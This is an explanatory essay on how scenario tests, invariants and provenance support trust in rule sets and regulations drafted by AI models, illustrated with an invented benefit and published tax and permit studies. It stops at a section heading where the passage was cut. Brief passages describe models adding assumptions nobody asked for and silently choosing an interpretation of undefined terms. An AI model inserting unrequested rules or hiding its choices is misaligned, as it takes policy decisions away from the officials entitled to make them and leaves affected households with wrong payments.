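# Trusting rules written by AI: how tests, invariants and provenance combine as evidence

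## What AI-written rules are and where errors enter

Written rules often determine how much tax someone owes, whether a family qualifies for a benefit, which nurses may open a patient's file, and whether a company will refund a hotel bill. Programmers have turned such rules into software by hand for decades. Large language models, AI systems that produce text and code from written instructions, now do part of that work. A rule counts as AI-written if a model produced its wording or code, even if people later edited and approved it. A rule set is a group of rules that together turn facts about a case into a decision or an amount. Its source text is the law, policy or instruction that the rules have to carry out.

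The appeal of AI-written rules is largely their lower cost. The US tax agency's filing system, Direct File, took more than two years and at least $16 million to build, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) note in *Law And Order*. They had models translate tax forms and filing instructions into executable functions, one for each cell of a form that a taxpayer would otherwise work out by hand. The complete program covers 26 forms and has more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

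One of those functions caps the deduction for state and local taxes. The cap starts at $40,000, falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, and stops falling at $10,000, with half of each figure for married people who file separately. The comment above the code bases the income test on modified adjusted gross income, which adds back certain foreign and territorial earnings, but the code uses the unmodified figure as an approximation. The two are equal for most filers, but they may differ for someone with high earnings abroad, and the function can then allow too large a deduction. Rule sets typically drift from their source text through small choices like this one.

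### Writing the rules once, or deciding every case

An official can also give an AI model the policy and the facts of each case and have it return an answer directly, without writing any rules. In *Can AI Make the Rules?*, Heckel and Saad (2026) compared this arrangement with several in which an AI model helps write a program or an executable model that then runs without it. They tested each on a fragment of UK income tax. The AI model's direct answers differed most from the reference calculation, and Heckel and Saad judged the errors impossible to debug systematically.

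The difference matters to anyone who has to vouch for the decisions. As the lawyer Ascher (2026) explains in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, a language model's responses depend partly on chance, so the same model may answer the same question differently at different times. An assessor can estimate how often such a system errs, but has no fixed set of rules to inspect. Unchanged code gives the same result for the same inputs, so what an assessor learns about it today still holds next month.

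Heckel and Saad found that generated code applied its misinterpretations consistently. A model that decides each case may get one family's claim wrong and the next one right, whereas a frozen rule set that contains a misreading gets every affected family's claim wrong each month until someone notices, but one correction then fixes them all. Heckel and Saad also warn that regenerating the code can produce a different program, so evidence about one version of a rule set does not carry over to the next.

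Some systems mix the two arrangements. A model extracts figures from payslips and letters, and fixed rules then compute the amount. The rules in such a system are stable, but every decision still depends on the facts the model extracts.

Three kinds of evidence can support trust in a fixed rule set. A scenario test runs a concrete case through the rules and compares the result with an expected answer, which is assumed to be correct. An invariant is a declared property that must hold for every possible case, such as "support is never negative". Provenance is the record of where a rule, number or fact came from, in which version, and who or what changed it.

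Expected answers can also be wrong. Heckel and Saad measured error as distance from their own reference model and concluded that some of that distance arose because one generated program was "more correct" than the reference.

### Regulations that AI drafts in prose

Models also draft rules that are not run as code, such as government regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with Google's Gemini model, citing department records and interviews with six staff members. One employee recalled that, at a demonstration to more than 100 staff the previous month, the presenter put Gemini's share of the work at 80% to 90%. The sample draft appeared to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the legally binding part. A staff member briefed on the matter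 said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished. Four senior federal technology officials knew of no such plan at other agencies.

Later sources suggest that the practice is wider, though they do not tie it to particular regulations. According to Ascher, the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts regulatory documents. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, pitched a similar tool to the housing department, promising to cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. The housing department did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it had deployed the tool. By September the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling was describing AI drafting of regulations as "no longer hypothetical" in an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers,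 Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Dooling adds that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI text can pass undetected. People who rely on a regulation therefore cannot reliably find out whether a model drafted it.

Agencies are more open about using AI to sort public comments on proposed rules. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative tool that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. This sorting can shape the rule that follows, although the tool does not write it.

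Of the three kinds of evidence, only provenance applies directly to rules written in prose. Tests do not, because a computer cannot run a paragraph of regulation on a case. A lawyer can apply the paragraph to an imagined case by hand, which often exposes a gap, but the answer then depends on the lawyer's interpretation as well as the wording. Invariants are usually checked with a solver, a program that either finds a case that breaks a logical condition or proves that none exists. A solver needs its input in logic, so someone must first translate the regulation, and any proof then applies to the translation rather than the original text.

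The contents of a provenance record for prose are fairly clear, but it is less clear whether such a record will exist. *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* (Ascher) lists what members of the public should ask an agency, including which AI product it used, what prompts staff entered, what came back, and how they used and checked the output. A U.S. Department of Transportation order (2026), headed 26 August although its effective date still reads "July XX", requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results that go into a final action document. Under the same order, the department's systems destroy prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first move anything that counts as a federal record into a proper recordkeeping system, but using AI does not automatically create such a record, according to National Archives guidance covered in *National Archives says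 agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). The prompts behind a regulation may therefore survive only if somebody decides within a week that they are worth keeping.

Even with a full record, the reviewer's job is hard. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, Skerry argues that reviewers must verify every item a draft relies on and also work out what the model missed, which would likely take longer than having experts do the work from the start. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, so its estimate of the effort is partisan. The point about omissions doesn't depend on that estimate. Ascher, who is friendlier to the technology, illustrates it with an agency lawyer who can check whether a rule fits the holding of one court case but would have a much harder time confirming that it fits all the relevant precedent.

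One model may draft a regulation that another model later turns into code. Even code that follows the regulation exactly will then carry out any mistakes it contains.

### The four links

A correct decision normally depends on four links: the right source text, a correct reading of it, a correct encoding of that reading, and true facts about the case. A decision can also be correct by luck, because two errors cancel or because an error is in a part of the rules that the case doesn't use.

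The right source text is the correct version of the correct document, with enough authority to settle the matter. Han and colleagues used the tax agency's instructions because these are concrete, logically organised and need less legal interpretation than statutes. They acknowledge that forms and instructions carry less legal authority than statutes and regulations. Using the instructions is a sensible choice for building a tax calculator, but a program can match them exactly and still give the wrong tax if they depart from the statute.

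Prose can leave a question open for years, but code has to return a result. Whoever writes the code must therefore choose, knowingly or not, a reading, which is an interpretation of what the source text requires. In *Towards a Flexiformal Legal Domain Model (FlexiLDM)*, Basaran and Kohlhase explain that putting law into formal terms removes ambiguity and vagueness but reduces flexibility, scope and legibility. They also show how easily familiar words can mislead. "Murder" and the German "Mord" are treated as translations of each other, but German law requires a reprehensible motive, manner or purpose for "Mord", in addition to an intentional killing. The meaning of "household" or "income" can likewise change from one statute to the next.

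An encoding is the executable form of a reading, such as code or logical formulas. Han and colleagues stress that a well-formed program may encode a different rule from the legal text. This is the danger at this stage, because a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, will still accept the program, and it will run smoothly.

The facts are the rules' inputs, such as ages, earnings, dates and who lives at an address. Even flawless rules will give a wrong amount if someone enters the wrong income.

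Reading errors and encoding errors are the hardest to tell apart, particularly when a model goes from statute to code in one step without stating its interpretation. Heckel and Saad avoid this by adding a plain-language rule between the statute and the code. The model drafts the rule in English and a person corrects it. A model then translates the corrected rule into a structured format, from which ordinary scripts generate the executable version. A reviewer can check the reading by comparing the English rule with the law, and check the encoding by comparing the executable version with the English rule.

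Their own example shows why the middle step needs careful checking. The requirement defines self-employment profit as revenue minus *allowable* expenses, but the corrected English rule sets net income to revenue minus expenses. Without the word "allowable", the rule no longer covers which expenses qualify, so whoever enters the figure has to decide. This moves a point of law out of the rules and into the facts, which is fine as long as the person entering the figure knows about it.

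### An invented benefit

A small invented benefit, household support, is enough to show all four links at work. Its source text, as amended, is as follows.

> A household receives support for a month if its countable income for that month is at most $2,000, plus $500 for each member after the first. The limit does not apply if any member is aged 60 or over. Support is $600 less 30% of countable income above $1,000, and is never below zero. Countable income is income less child-care costs.

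The last sentence came in with the amendment. Before it, countable income was simply the household's income, with no deduction.

In symbols, let *n* be the number of members and *c* the countable income for the month. Then:

- limit = 2,000 + 500 × (*n* − 1)
- the household qualifies if *c* ≤ limit, or if any member's age ≥ 60
- support for a household that qualifies = max(0, 600 − 0.30 × max(0, *c* − 1,000))

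Suppose two parents in their thirties have one child, an income of $2,600 and child-care costs of $400. Their countable income is $2,200. The limit for three people is $3,000, so they qualify. Their countable income exceeds $1,000 by $1,200, 30% of that excess is $360, and they receive $240.

Under the formula, support falls to zero once countable income reaches $3,000, because 30% of the $2,000 above the threshold is the full $600. The income limit is $3,000 for a household of three and higher for larger households, so any of these households that exceeds its limit would have received nothing anyway. The limit therefore changes the amount paid only to households of one or two people.

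### Six faults

Suppose a model has turned this text into code that runs without errors, but six faults have entered the system. Each row of the table shows one fault on its own and a household it affects. Only the household in the first row includes anyone aged 60 or over, and only the one in the fourth has child-care costs.

| Fault | Link | Household | Correct support | Support with the fault |
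|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Over 60" in place of "60 or over" | Encoding | One person aged exactly 60, income $2,400 | $180 | Refused |
| 2. $500 allowed for every member, including the first | Reading | One person, income $2,300 | Refused | $210 |
| 3. No floor at zero | Encoding | Four people, income $3,400 | $0 | −$120 |
| 4. Definition of income from before the amendment | Source text | Three people, income $2,600, child care $400 | $240 | $120 |
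| 5. No one has settled whether a lodger is a "member" | Reading | One person and a lodger with no income, household income $2,300 | $210 or refused | Whichever the code happens to give |
| 6. Yearly income spread evenly over the months | Facts | One person earning $3,000 a month for six months, then nothing for six | Refused for six months, then $600 a month | $450 every month |

Faults 1 and 2 are both off-by-one errors in the code. Fault 1 has "greater than" instead of "at least", and fault 2 has *n* instead of *n* − 1. However, they entered at different links. With fault 1, the model's plain-language version of the rule correctly has "60 or over", and the code departs from it. With fault 2, the plain-language version already grants $500 to every member, and the code implements that exactly. A reviewer who compared only the code with the plain-language version would find fault 1 and miss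 fault 2. In a different project, either error could have entered at the other link, so the wrong line of code alone does not show where the error entered.

Fault 2 also raises the limit by $500 for every household in the programme, but it changes payments only for one- and two-person households, for the reason given above. Those affected receive money they should not, so they have little reason to complain. Fault 3 occurs only when a household has countable income above $3,000 and still qualifies, which requires either four or more members or someone aged 60 or over. Depending on the payment system, the resulting negative amount might be ignored, rejected or recorded as a debt.

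Fault 4 can occur even when every step after the choice of document is correct. In the table's example, the model read and encoded the old definition correctly, but the family loses half its support because someone supplied the text from before the amendment.

Fault 5 differs from the others because no correct amount exists yet. The source text doesn't define "member", and an agency or a court could reasonably decide that a lodger is one or isn't. If the lodger is a member, the household's limit is $2,500 and it receives $210; if not, the limit is $2,000 and it receives nothing. If a lodger aged 62 counts as a member, there is no limit at all. The code has to treat lodgers in some way, so the model will have picked an answer, quite possibly without flagging the choice. Basaran and Kohlhase would leave such hard terms outside the formal rules, to keep visible room for a human decision. In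 household support, an official would record whether each lodger is a member. The programme would still need a policy on lodgers, but the code would no longer contain an unapproved one.

Fault 6 arises before the rules run. The system that supplies incomes holds a correct yearly total of $18,000 and divides it by twelve, which gives $1,500 for months in which the person earned either $3,000 or nothing. The rules then correctly compute a payment of $450 from the wrong monthly income. Over the year the person receives $5,400 instead of the $3,600 due, but is still underpaid by $150 in each of the six months without earnings. If the rule set itself had averaged the income, as an interpretation of "income for that month", the same wrong payments would have come from a misreading.

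## How accurate AI-written rules are before they are checked

The six faults in Household support were put there for the example. Finding out how many faults a model leaves in a real rule set takes experiments, and in published ones models got anywhere from fewer than half of cases to all of them right. These experiments differed in their source texts, the models used, the amount of help given and what counted as correct.

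### Tax forms, one cell at a time

The highest scores come from the tax program that Han and colleagues built. A script lists every cell on a form and creates an empty function for each one. In the last step of one-pass translation, the model receives the form, the official instructions and the empty functions, and fills in the code.

Two other methods then repair the code using sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. In self-debugging, an established technique, the model receives the results of running the program and revises the whole program. Han and colleagues' method compares each cell with its expected value, and the model rewrites only the functions that produced wrong values. Each method can run for up to 20 rounds.

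Han and colleagues then froze each program and ran it on returns that had not been used to write or repair it. These came from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), in which Bock, Molisee and colleagues published some of the returns that the company Column Tax uses to test its software. Accountants wrote the returns, and a conventional tax engine verified them. For comparison, models also worked out the 2025 returns directly, without writing rules. The table gives the share of returns in which every evaluated cell was correct.

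| Model and tax year | Direct calculation with web search | One-pass translation | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, 2025 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2025 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2025 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5, 2025 | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| GPT-6, 2024 | – | 100% | 86.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2024 | – | 92.2% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
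| GPT-5.5, 2024 | – | 29.4% | 72.5% | 35.3% |

With GPT-6, one-pass translation beat direct calculation by 95% to 66%, but these percentages may be based on different numbers of test returns. Han and colleagues report 51 returns, which fits the 2024 percentages but not the 2025 ones. The 2025 percentages for translation and repair fit 40 returns (95% is 38 of 40), while those for direct calculation fit 50 (66% is 33 of 50). If the 40 returns are a subset of the 50, and the translated rules would have failed the other ten, GPT-6's one-pass translation would have 38 of 50 right, or 76%. Its advantage would then be 10 points instead of 29. With Claude Opus 5.5, direct calculation did better than one-pass translation.

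If the expected answers are correct, a score of 95% means that the rules are wrong somewhere, not that they have a 95% chance of being right. Han and colleagues scored ten one-pass translations, seven for 2025 and three for 2024, and only GPT-6's 2024 version got every return right. Even that result is compatible with an error rate of a few per cent. Household support is far smaller than a set of 26 tax forms, so a model has fewer chances to go wrong, but an assessor still has to ask separately how many cases come out right and whether the rule set is free of faults.

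The share of correct cells can also be misleading. GPT-5.5's repaired program for 2024 got 91.4% of cells right but only 35.3% of returns. Han and colleagues traced most of the failures to line 35a of the main tax form, which gives the refund. The model had encoded that line wrongly, so every return with a refund failed. Errors also accumulate along a calculation, and some cells depend on a chain of 30 steps. If each of 30 functions had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 30 would be right only 74% of the time.

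### Repair can also do damage

Han and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary self-debugging with both Claude models in 2025. They suspect that Anthropic has optimised these models for debugging whole programs, so pointing them to individual cells adds little. With GPT-5.5, cell-by-cell repair did better than self-debugging, raising the score from 17.5% to 95%. With Claude Opus 5.5, the method scored 85% and self-debugging 95%, a gap of four returns out of 40. Since one bad cell can spoil many returns, a single function could account for the gap.

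In 2024, self-debugging made good programs worse. GPT-6's program fell from all 51 returns right to 44, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 47 to 39. A plausible explanation is that the model broke code the held-out returns needed while revising the whole program to fit a few sample returns. The repair set had at most two returns per form and exercised only 44% of the program's branches (the alternative paths code can take), so a model could break one of the remaining paths without causing a visible failure. Anyone who accepts a repaired rule set should compare it with the unrepaired version on cases that the repair did not use.

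The held-out returns exercised about 73% of the branches, so the scores don't cover the rest. To check beyond the returns, Han and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen cells written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions. For each cell, a coding agent tried either to prove that the two versions agree on every input or to find an input on which they differ. It proved agreement for 43 cells and found a difference in seven, six of which were Claude's errors.

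One of these was in the Virginia form. Claude's code looked for a spouse's date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", but the label in the input file is "SpouseDOB:", with a colon. The program ran normally but never counted any spouse as 65 or over. A test return without an older spouse would have passed.

### Errors in the reference

In the seventh cell, the mistake was in the reference, which gave $400,000 for qualifying widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000. If a test had taken its expected answer from that reference, correct code would have failed.

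Heckel and Saad ran into this problem when they compared four ways to build a UK income tax calculator. In the first, a model answered each case directly. In the second, it wrote Python code from the requirements. In the third, it expanded the requirements into a specification and then wrote code from that. The fourth was their own pipeline, with its human-corrected English rules, and they used it as the reference for the other three. The test cases included incomes near allowance thresholds, changes of tax band, and mixtures of income sources and deductions. They scored each version by its mean absolute error, the average size of its differences from the reference in either direction.

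They judged the third version "more correct" than the reference. While writing the specification, the model had added assumptions missing from the reference, and these increased the measured error. The additions happened to be improvements, but in another project the same behavior could introduce rules nobody had asked for, and the score would look the same.

The same effect can occur with household support. Suppose the reference still uses the definition of income from before the amendment, while the AI-written rules use the current one. For the family with $400 of child-care costs, the rules correctly give $240 and the reference gives $120, so the comparison records a $120 error against the rules.

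An average can also make a serious fault look small. Suppose the rules have only the "over 60" fault, and one of 100 test households is a single person aged exactly 60 with an income of $2,400. That person loses $180 and the other 99 households get the right amount. The mean absolute error is then $1.80, which an assessor who saw only the average might take for rounding.

### Permits and policy documents

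The Dutch government runs a portal where people can check whether an activity, such as putting up a wind turbine, requires a permit. Experts wrote the decision models behind it by hand. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.1 could recreate 95 of these models from the legal text. Graus switched off GPT-5.1's reasoning, gave it one worked example per attempt and ran five attempts for each decision model. The results are probably worse than current systems would achieve, because of these choices and because GPT-5.1 is now a year old.

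Graus scored the generated models on structural similarity and outcome similarity. Structural similarity is how closely the layout of inputs and decision steps matches the official model's. Telling GPT-5.1 which inputs and outputs the official model uses raised this score by 37% to 54%. Outcome similarity is the share of test cases in which the generated and official models give the same result. Graus could measure it for 58 models by running 13,080 combinations of inputs. Even with the inputs and outputs supplied, average agreement was only 51% to 53%.

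That average is not the share of citizens who would get the right answer, because the tests gave rare combinations of inputs the same weight as common ones. Agreement also varied by type of model. Models that check whether an application is complete answer yes or no, and they reached 59% to 60% agreement, when random guessing would average 50%. Models that decide which legal duty applies have more possible answers and reached 40% to 43%. Of the 24 models in that second group, 17 contain a placeholder input that is always false, and excluding those 17 raised agreement to 57%.

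Results varied a lot between attempts. When only the best of the five attempts is counted, 19 of the 58 generated models matched the official one completely and 29 agreed with it at least 90% of the time. An agency encoding a new law would have no official model to compare against, so it would not know which attempt to keep.

Structural similarity to the official model was also a poor guide to how often a generated model agreed with it. A generated model for wind turbine noise scored 0.85 out of 1 for structural similarity but agreed with the official model in only 30% of cases. Another, for alarm systems, agreed every time, even though it had two decision steps and the official model had nine. GPT-5.1 had left out steps that passed a value along unchanged.

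Many policy documents have no official program to compare with, so Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used human annotators in *Executable Governance for AI*. Their system turns policy passages into structured records, with separate fields for whom a rule covers, its conditions, its exceptions and what it requires. They applied it to parts of the EU's AI Act, a US framework for managing AI risk, the US health privacy rule (HIPAA), and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI.

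The system produced a matching rule for 55% of the passages that annotators had marked in the AI Act and 76% of those in HIPAA, with the other two documents in between. The contents of the rules' fields matched less well, with average similarity between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Datla and colleagues describe their rules as closely matching strong human baselines, which is a fair description of how well the system finds passages but a generous one of how well it fills in the fields.

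A low similarity score does not prove that a rule is wrong, because two records can express the same condition in different words and a language model did much of the scoring. The annotators' agreement with each other on whom a rule covers was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Still, the failures that Datla and colleagues list would matter in any benefit system. The extraction dropped or softened qualifiers, mishandled exceptions inside exceptions, and confused "may", "should" and "shall". In household support, losing the words "after the first" would cause fault 2. A model also judged that only 59% of the extracted rules were testable, and that only a third of those from the AI Act were.

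### Programs that crash and programs that mislead

An error that stops a program usually does little harm, because someone notices it before any household gets a wrong payment. An error is more dangerous when the program runs and returns a believable amount. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) counted these two kinds of error separately in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*. They tested models on 100 invented tax cases and nine sections of the US tax code, which earlier researchers had edited to be self-contained and unambiguous. For each case, a model either answered directly or wrote a program containing the relevant law and the facts. If the program crashed, gave unusable output or ran for more than ten seconds, the case counted as unanswered.

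| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76% |
| GPT-5, program | 53 | 13 | 34 | 80% |
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56% |
| o3, program | 75 | 15 | 10 | 83% |
| GPT-5, with the law already coded by hand | 86 | 9 | 5 | 91% |

When GPT-5 wrote programs instead of answering directly, its wrong answers fell from 24 to 13, but a third of the cases went unanswered. The programs that ran were right 80% of the time, hardly better than its direct answers. The older o3 gained much more from writing programs. For both models, about one in five or six of the programs that ran gave the wrong tax, so a program's running is weak evidence that its rules are right.

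In the last row, the model was given a hand-coded version of the law and five similar cases to imitate, so it only had to translate the facts. It still got nine cases wrong. Even a correct rule set would not have prevented those errors, because they arose at the fourth link.

Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the errors would cost, counting overpaid tax, penalties for large underpayments and $270 for each unanswered case. With the hand-coded law, GPT-4.1 got 87 cases right and eight wrong, about as good a result as GPT-5's. But its average cost was $248 a case, compared with $16 for GPT-5. The $248 figure is very uncertain, which suggests that a few huge errors account for most of it.

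Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports both kinds of failure in experiments that Kennan, Singh and colleagues at Georgetown University began in 2024. The experiments used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the scores are out of date. Without the states' policy manuals, GPT-4o got none of the income and asset limits right for food assistance in three states. When given passages from the manuals, it got nearly every rule right.

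The Georgetown team then had GPT-4o write code to decide who must register for work under Georgia's food assistance rules. One program crashed because it looked up a person's school status without first collecting it. In another attempt, the model summarised the policy, outlined the logic and then wrote the code. The outline exempted every carer, although the policy exempts only people caring for a child under six or for someone incapacitated. The code repeated the gaps in the outline but crashed for a different reason. A programmer who fixed only the crash could have ended up with a program that ran but exempted the wrong people.

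The intermediate steps did not help there because nobody corrected them, as a person does in Heckel and Saad's pipeline.

### From forms to statutes

The GPT-6 scores come from forms with detailed instructions. Forms are easier to encode than statutes for two reasons. The tax agency puts each year's changes into one document, whereas changes to a statute may be scattered across amendments and cross-references. A completed return also contains the value of every cell, so a wrong result can be traced to the function that caused it. Statutes usually don't provide these intermediate values.

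The people who draft a form have also already interpreted much of the rules' wording. A form for household support might ask for the number of members, "not counting lodgers", then tell the applicant to subtract one and multiply by $500. A model working from that form would be unlikely to make fault 2, and the question behind fault 5 would not come up.

Some direct evidence suggests that statutes are harder. For the Dutch models that decide which legal duty applies, Graus found that structural similarity fell from 0.56 for the texts with the shortest sentences to 0.22 for those with the longest, and from 0.60 for the texts with the fewest cross-references to 0.37 for those with the most. However, cross-references made almost no difference for the models that check applications, and structural similarity is a poor measure of whether the answers are right.

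*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on US tax law, airline baggage policies, immigration appeals and state housing law. On a deliberately difficult set of tax calculations, the best model got 44.4% right. Many of the programs ran but gave a wrong answer. The paper also examines hard cases that three OpenAI models failed on every attempt. In housing law, at least 93% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. With baggage fees, at least 75% came from arithmetic or thresholds. The right rule in a baggage policy is fairly easy to find, and most of the difficulty is in the arithmetic.

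None of these studies tested GPT-6 on statutes, so it is hard to say how much lower it would score on them than on forms. The statute experiments used models from 2025, and older models did badly on forms too. GPT-5.5's one-pass translation got only 17.5% of the 2025 returns right. Part of the difference in accuracy between forms and statutes may therefore come from the statute experiments' use of older models.

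The edited tax code that Jurayj and colleagues used is the closest match for household support. Both are short and self-contained, and for the tax code, programs that ran were right about four times in five. But earlier researchers had removed the ambiguities from that text, whereas household support still leaves "member" undefined. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes with the limit and the amounts, and it might point out the missing definition.

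## Testing the rules on scenarios

Depending on the cases chosen, scenario tests can catch most of the faults in a small rule set or almost none. A sensible order is to list the conditions in the source text, choose cases on each side of every threshold, add cases that combine conditions, add some ordinary cases, write down the expected answers, run the tests and investigate the failures.

### Choosing the cases

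The list of conditions should come from the source text, because the code may have left one out. For household support, the list has the income limit, the age exemption, the 30% reduction, the floor at zero and the child-care deduction. A busy tester might write these six cases.

| Household | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| One person aged 35, income $800 | $600 |
| One person aged 35, income $1,500 | $450 |
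| One person aged 35, income $3,200 | Refused |
| One person aged 72, income $2,400 | $180 |
| Two people in their thirties, income $2,200 | $240 |
| Two parents in their thirties and a child, income $2,600, child care $400 | $240 |

The suite covers households under and over the limit, an exempt older person, full and reduced payments, and a family with child-care costs. A rule set with faults 1 and 2 still passes all six tests, because each fault changes the result only near a threshold and the suite has no cases there. The 72-year-old is exempt whether the code has "60 or over" or "over 60". The single person with $3,200 is over both the correct limit of $2,000 and the faulty limit of $2,500.

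A single person aged exactly 60 with an income of $2,300 exposes fault 1. Their income is over the limit, so they can qualify only through the age exemption. They should get $210, but with "over 60" in the code they get nothing. A single person aged 40 with the same income exposes fault 2. They should get nothing, but with the faulty limit they get $210.

The income in the age test matters as much as the age. A 60-year-old with an income of $1,800 is under the limit and gets $360 whether or not the exemption works. To test one condition, the tester has to set the others so that this condition alone decides the result. The next suite does that for most of the rule.

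| Household | Expected answer | What a wrong result might mean |
|---|---|---|
| One person aged 59, income $2,300 | Refused | The exemption starts too early |
| One person aged 60, income $2,300 | $210 | Fault 1 |
| One person aged 40, income $2,300 | Refused | Fault 2 |
| One person aged 40, income $2,000 | $300 | "Below" the limit in place of "at most" |
| One person aged 40, income $900 | $600 | The 30% adjustment also applies below $1,000 |
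| Two people aged 45 and 62, income $2,700 | $90 | The code checks only the applicant's age |
| Two parents in their thirties and two children, income $3,400 | $0 | Fault 3 |
| A parent aged 35 and a child, income $2,700, child care $300 | $180 | Fault 4 |

Age thresholds also depend on dates, which cause trouble in real systems. In *direct file is open source*, alexthemark, who led the technical work on the Direct File pilot, describes two US tax rules that define being 65 differently. Someone whose 65th birthday fell on January 1, 2025 counted as 65 in the 2024 tax year for the standard deduction, but as 64 for the earned income tax credit. During development, the team's software got the standard deduction wrong for people born on January 1, according to *Tax Logic Testing Strategy* (2023), a planning document from the US Internal Revenue Service. Household support has a similar gap, because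 its source text doesn't settle whether someone who turns 60 on the 20th is "aged 60" for that month.

Combining conditions quickly produces many cases. Three income levels around the limit, three ages around 60, four household sizes, and child care or no child care make 72 combinations. A computer can run these in a moment, but somebody has to work out the 72 expected answers. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations, so testers of larger rule sets have to choose which to test. The most useful combinations are those where one condition changes the effect of another. In the last row of the table, the child-care deduction brings the household under its limit, so code that omits the deduction refuses the claim.

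Ordinary cases are still worth adding, because they can expose problems that nobody thought to put on the list.

### How the Direct File team did it

Test cases invented by one person tend to reflect that person's circumstances. To avoid this, the Direct File team had everyone build a tax return by hand, because alexthemark wanted "messy human data". Designers filed as heads of household and engineers as married people. The team built most of the first 60 or so returns in a single morning.

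The exercise exposed a bug unrelated to tax law, which was that the software couldn't handle accented letters in names such as José. alexthemark had missed the bug while testing with names like "Alex" and "Test E Testerface". The library now holds 161 complete returns covering different family situations, incomes, credits and deductions. The team had its software rerun them automatically to catch unexpected changes.

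The IRS team also decided where to test hardest. Direct File stores tax information as "facts", which can be answers from the taxpayer or values calculated from them. Of roughly 800 facts at the end of 2023, the team singled out about 140 that more than one part of the program used. The vast majority of bugs during development had involved these facts, because the program had either collected too little information or calculated something wrongly. In household support, the number of members would be a good fact to test more, since an error there changes the limit.

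The library's weakness was record-keeping. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined 60 of the 7,254 entries in the project's issue tracker and couldn't trace any of them to a type of test in the test plan, according to its report *The Direct File Pilot Deployed Successfully* (2024). Only 10 of the 21 closed testing entries had enough documentation to show how or why the team had closed them. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, so these figures don't give a rate for the whole tracker, but they do show why a tester should note which sentence of the source text each case tests. In the six-case suite for household support, such notes would have shown that no case tests "never below zero".

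Omissions are hard to notice without a list like that. Testers find it easier to see a mistake on a screen than to realise that a whole screen or question is missing, according to *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology* (Thomas, Given and Zucker, 2026), written by three people involved in building Direct File and studying its tools. It also reports that testing happens too late, under time pressure, and that creating a scenario and recognising a correct result usually takes an expert.

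### Where expected answers come from

A tester should write down the expected answer before running the case. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to accept a plausible result from the program, such as $180, without working it out. The expected answer can come from an official worked example, an expert, an existing calculator or a past decision, and any of these can be wrong.

Official worked examples carry the most authority, but they are usually few and tend to cover simple situations. They also go out of date, so correct code can fail a test taken from a leaflet printed before the rule changed. Borrowed test suites carry the same risk. The IRS's *Direct File* repository offers its test cases to other developers, but they reflect the law for the 2024 tax year.

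Experts can work out answers for cases that no leaflet covers. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes how some public administrations have whole departments that interpret the law, calculate results by hand and compare them with the software's output. The paper notes that this is slow and expensive, and that testers can still miss unusual cases. Experts also make arithmetic slips and misread the law. If two experts work separately, comparing their answers will expose many of the slips, but both may have learned the same misreading. The IRS team relied on experts' manual testing to find its own misunderstandings of the tax code, and used automated scenario tests mainly to detect when a change had broken something.

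An existing calculator can supply thousands of answers in minutes, but some may be wrong, as the $400,000 figure in the tax experiment's reference program was. Comparing two calculators is useful because at least one must be wrong when they disagree. Goutagny and colleagues found small rounding differences between two ways of running the same legal program, and its developers corrected one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially if one calculator's programmers copied from the other.

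Past decisions have the advantage of real, often untidy facts, but they may rest on old law or on a caseworker's error that nobody appealed. Goutagny and colleagues note that Canada's Phoenix payroll system caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants. An agency that took its expected answers from Phoenix's payments would have made those errors part of the specification for the replacement system.

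Some tests use the program's own earlier behaviour as the expected answer. Direct File's developers stored the sequence of screens for each scenario and compared it with the sequence after every change. A developer who had meant to change the sequence could save the new version as the expected one, according to *Tax Logic*, a guide in the project's repository. These tests detect accidental changes with little effort, but they can't show that the original sequence was right. One new screen can also cause a hundred tests to fail, and a developer who approves all the new sequences at once may approve a mistake among them.

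An AI model can propose expected answers too, but if it also wrote the rules, it may repeat its own misreading. When nobody can work out the exact amount, testers can still compare related cases, for example by checking that a pay rise never increases support.

When testers try to write down the expected answer for a case, they sometimes find that there isn't one. A case with a lodger, for example, should stay open until someone with authority decides whether lodgers are members. If the tester records the code's output as the expected answer, the test hides fault 5, and the model's guess becomes policy.

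### Running the tests and investigating failures

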